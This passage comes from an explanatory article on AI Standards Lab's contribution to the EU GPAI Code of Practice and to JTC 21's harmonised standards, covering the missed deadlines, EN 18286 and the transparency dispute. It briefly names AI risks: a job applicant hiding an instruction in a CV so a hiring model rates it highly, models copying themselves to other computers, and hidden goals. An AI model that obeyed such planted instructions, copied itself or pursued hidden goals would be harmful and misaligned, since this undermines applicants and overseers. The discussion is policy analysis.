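On his website, Gil calls the lab "a key contributor to the final GPAI Code of Practice". There is little doubt that the lab contributed. Gil mentioned its support for the code during the drafting, and San Joaquin, a research analyst at the lab since August 2024, lists contributing to the code as his work there. However, both accounts come from inside the lab, and only Gil describes its contribution as key.

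A participant list could confirm that the lab took part, but with nearly 1,000 participants, that would be weak evidence of influence. A specific acknowledgement from one of the chairs would be better evidence, and a dated submission whose wording appears in the next draft would be the best. Some participants published enough for outsiders to check their influence. For example, ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) objected that the word "Trustworthy" had disappeared from the code's title. The final title doesn't include the word either, so the objection apparently did not succeed.

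Neither Gil nor San Joaquin identifies a clause that came from the lab. The closest to a traceable proposal is in Gil's exchange with Hernández, where he mentioned possibly merging parts of an appendix into the list of selected risks. The experts did rearrange the appendices in the final code, but he hadn't said whose idea the merger was, and they could have had other reasons. The code also requires signatories to examine the "sources" of systemic risk, which resembles the wording of the lab's catalogue, but the experts could have taken the word from the same law and standards that the catalogue drew on.

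The public evidence does not show how much the lab influenced the code, and Gil is the only source for the word "key". His claim is plausible, because the lab had published its catalogue only weeks before the first draft, and participants had two weeks to comment, which gave an advantage to those with text ready.

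## The standards committee from missed deadlines to a first cited standard, 2025 to 2026

AI Standards Lab's work in the standards committee, JTC 21, is harder to trace than its work on the Code of Practice because the committee doesn't publish its working drafts. The lab's link to the committee is Koen Holtman, who takes part as a Dutch expert. In June 2025, the online guide by Pouget and colleagues described him as a standards expert at the lab.

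Most of the text from the 2023 camp dealt with risk management, so it was probably meant for the standard that supports Article 9. The titles of two pieces written for JTC 21 are public. One, from August 2023, is about privacy risks and information hazards (knowledge that could help someone do harm) from large language models. The other, planned for May 2024, is about managing such risks. The titles don't show whether the committee used any of this work.

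### What the confidentiality rules cover

The European Commission described the committee's rules in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Working documents should stay within the bodies that take part in the work. Experts may not reveal who else attended a meeting or whom those people work for, unless the official minutes include that information or the people concerned agree. Even the committee's internal platform shows no affiliation for an expert except the national standards body that appointed them. Holtman's entry there would show his Dutch appointment but not the lab, and an entry for an engineer from a large AI company would likewise omit the company.

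The rules are looser for an expert's own writing. Experts sign over the rights to exploit their contributions, but they may keep using their own text as long as this doesn't harm the joint work. So the lab could probably publish passages it had submitted if it didn't describe the discussions about them.

Once a draft reaches public enquiry, anyone can also obtain it through a national standards body and comment on it. A reader could then compare it with the catalogue of risks and measures that the lab published in 2024. A distinctive example or definition that appeared in both would be decent evidence that the lab was the source, though not proof.

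### What frontier AI research can offer a standard for high-risk systems

The lab planned to focus on frontier AI, while the Commission had asked for standards on high-risk systems. The two overlap when a high-risk system, such as the tool for sorting job applications described earlier, contains a large language model. The model in that tool might reveal personal details from its training data or from another applicant's file. An applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to rate it highly. The vendor might rely on a test set in which many of the answers marked correct are wrong. Researchers have studied all three problems in general-purpose models, and a standard for high-risk systems could list them without going beyond its scope.

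Other research would be less useful. Whether a model can copy itself to other computers or help someone build a weapon is mainly a matter for the company that trained it, which the Code of Practice covers. A firm that buys access to the model usually can't inspect its training or change its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so it would struggle to carry out a duty to check for hidden goals.

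The Commission's checklist for accepting a standard narrows the choice further. Requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. A rule to check a random sample of test questions and report the error rate could meet these criteria fairly easily. Red teaming is harder to write down this way, because two skilled teams may find different things. Much of the lab's material would therefore probably work better as a list of things to consider than as tests to pass.

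### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of 30 April 2025. The Commission updated its request in June and moved the deadline to August 2025, but they missed that too, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The August deadline was hardly realistic, since an internal JTC 21 schedule had most of the standards arriving shortly after August 2026, according to May 2025 press reports cited by Pouget and colleagues. Even then, the first batch would cover only part of what the law requires.

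The delay came partly from having to write new text. European committees normally try to build on international standards, and one already existed for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission decided it was unsuitable for the Act because the two have different aims and define "risk" differently. The international standard defines risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a company's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. A firm could manage the risk of losing customers well and still do little about a tool that unfairly rejects applicants.

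In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. These sound more like problems of drafting and coordination than gaps in knowledge about AI. If so, the committee needed people who could write standards at least as much as it needed AI researchers, which fits the lab's original idea of supplying ready-made text.

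But the shortage is also long-standing. Pouget and colleagues note that the European standards organisations often deliver late even when they start early, citing medical devices, Gil's former industry, as an example. The experts are unpaid, CEN and CENELEC don't cover their travel, and joining a national committee typically requires a fee.

### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work at a meeting on 14 to 16 October 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts who were already active and have it finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement doesn't name. The committee's working groups would then receive the drafts "for information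 and final comments" before the public enquiry.

They also agreed to skip the formal vote on a draft if the enquiry went well. Any comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start preparing as soon as the first was published.

This saves time but disadvantages people outside the small group. Under the usual procedure, the threat of a later "no" vote gives the experts a reason to compromise. Without the second vote, a country that wants a clause changed must either reject the whole draft at enquiry or accept it unchanged. For example, a country that wants providers to consult the people affected by a hiring tool may well accept a standard without that duty rather than delay the only standard on the subject. A promised second version doesn't help applicants whom the tool sorts in the meantime.

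The measures also make it harder for a group like the lab to contribute. An expert outside the drafting group sees the text late, when the committee is more likely to accept a correction than a new list of hazards. Whether Holtman is in the group would matter a great deal, but the announcement doesn't list its members.

CEN-CENELEC called the package exceptional and temporary, and said the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. Given the missed deadlines, some shortcut was reasonable. It would have been easier to defend if CEN and CENELEC had published the names and employers of the small group's members.

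### New deadlines for high-risk systems

In May 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament adopted Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the rules on high-risk systems and cites the missing standards as one reason. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

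The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no current plans to do this, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards did not satisfy the law.

Pouget and colleagues suggest that providers should ideally have a standard about a year before they must comply. Even with the extra 16 months for Annex III, the committee would have to finish by December 2026 to give them that year. The period CEN and CENELEC set themselves in October 2025 ends that same month.

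### EN 18286 and the risk management standard

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 was the first standard to carry the presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A year earlier, CEN-CENELEC had been preparing to open the enquiry on the draft.

EN 18286 covers quality management, which Article 17 of the Act requires of every provider of a high-risk system. The provider must have written policies and procedures for tasks including designing and testing the system, managing data, monitoring the system after sale, reporting serious incidents and assigning responsibility to staff. The firm with the hiring tool would have to set out who checks the training data, who approves a new version, and what happens when a customer reports that the tool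 keeps rejecting older applicants.

Article 17 also requires the quality system to include the risk management system from Article 9. But a procedure for managing risk doesn't determine which risks the firm should look for or how much risk is acceptable, so a firm can document its risk assessment well even if the assessment is poor.

Those questions belong to the risk management standard, where the lab's material would also be most useful. In October 2026, European Parliament Research listed all the requested standards except EN 18286 as still under development. Nobody could yet rely on a harmonised standard for Article 9, though "under development" can mean anything from an unfinished draft to a text well into its approval.

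The same working group, the one that matters most to the lab, was responsible for both standards. Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an organisation that represents small and medium-sized companies, rather than from a large technology company. The convenor doesn't necessarily supply most of the group's text, however, and outsiders can't see who does.

### Who should write the rules?

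Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate the process. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a summary of its report, the group counted 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society.

The Commission says a questionnaire launched by the committee's inclusiveness group in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. That doesn't fit well with the campaign group's figures. Self-employed consultants may be counted as "independent" in the questionnaire but as consultants in the campaign group's figures. Some experts may also not have answered the questionnaire. The results are on the committee's internal platform,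 so outsiders can't check them.

A headcount is also a poor measure of who does the work. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and write proposals in between, while an academic may have to fit the committee around teaching. The EU does fund some groups to take part. The Commission gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million. The environmental group ECOS gets €833,000 a year, but the Commission says ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work.

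The Commission responds to the charge of dominance by saying that drafting requires technical and industrial expertise, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems. This is a good argument against excluding company engineers, who know how the systems are built and what a test costs. But publishing their employers' names would exclude nobody, so the argument is a poor reason to keep those names secret.

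Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Commission that there were no minutes and no list of participants. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standardisation and that the committee's code of conduct required it. Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that drafts have no legal effect until it cites the finished standard, so the public's right to read the law does not cover drafts or minutes. It also said that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

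The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. Her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but had not settled whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and participant lists. The question matters because people who want to influence a standard need to do so before it is final.

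The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use its powers to make the bodies more open, and issued a series of suggestions, which the Commission can decline. Two days later her office publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

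### A grant-funded lab on the committee

The lab helps most obviously with the shortage of labour, because it could pay analysts to write. It also doesn't sell an AI system that would have to meet the standard. A committee that needs technical knowledge but worries about depending on large companies should welcome its help.

However, it doesn't make the committee more representative. The lab's funders are private donors, several of whom have a particular interest in AI safety, and the camp team wanted its texts to reduce existential risk. That aim is reasonable, but it is still an interest, and pursuing it gives no extra time on the committee to someone mainly concerned about discrimination in hiring. AI Safety Camp lists $594,000 in grants for the project, which is more than the trade unions' federation gets from the Commission in a year for standards on every subject, although the lab's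 grants may have had to last longer.

The committee has some protection against any single interest. Experts must work for the "net benefit of the European community", even against the wishes of whoever pays them, and they must persuade the other experts before a text can go forward. The lab is also fairly open about its funding, since most of its known grants are public. Being equally open about the text it submits would address much of the remaining concern and help the lab show what it achieved.

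Gil's January 2025 statement that the EU standards would be "a lot weaker" without the camp project is also worth testing. He wrote it a month before the Commission's review found problems throughout the drafts, and 21 months before the Commission cited the first standard. Even if he was right about the drafts at the time, the experts may since have rewritten or removed the passages he had in mind. The risk management standard will be the best place to check, once it is public.

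### Gil's move to technical research

Gil moved to his advisory and board role at the lab to focus on technical safety research, which he now does at Pivotal Research. His interests include AI control (ways to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it has bad intentions).

One of Gil's concerns is that people may be unable to tell whether safety research done by AI systems is any good, which he calls the "discernment problem". He thinks there is a chance that the field will run into this soon, which could undermine plans to use AI to make AI safer step by step. He wrote a governance paper on the problem and a research agenda for testing it, but has paused the project.
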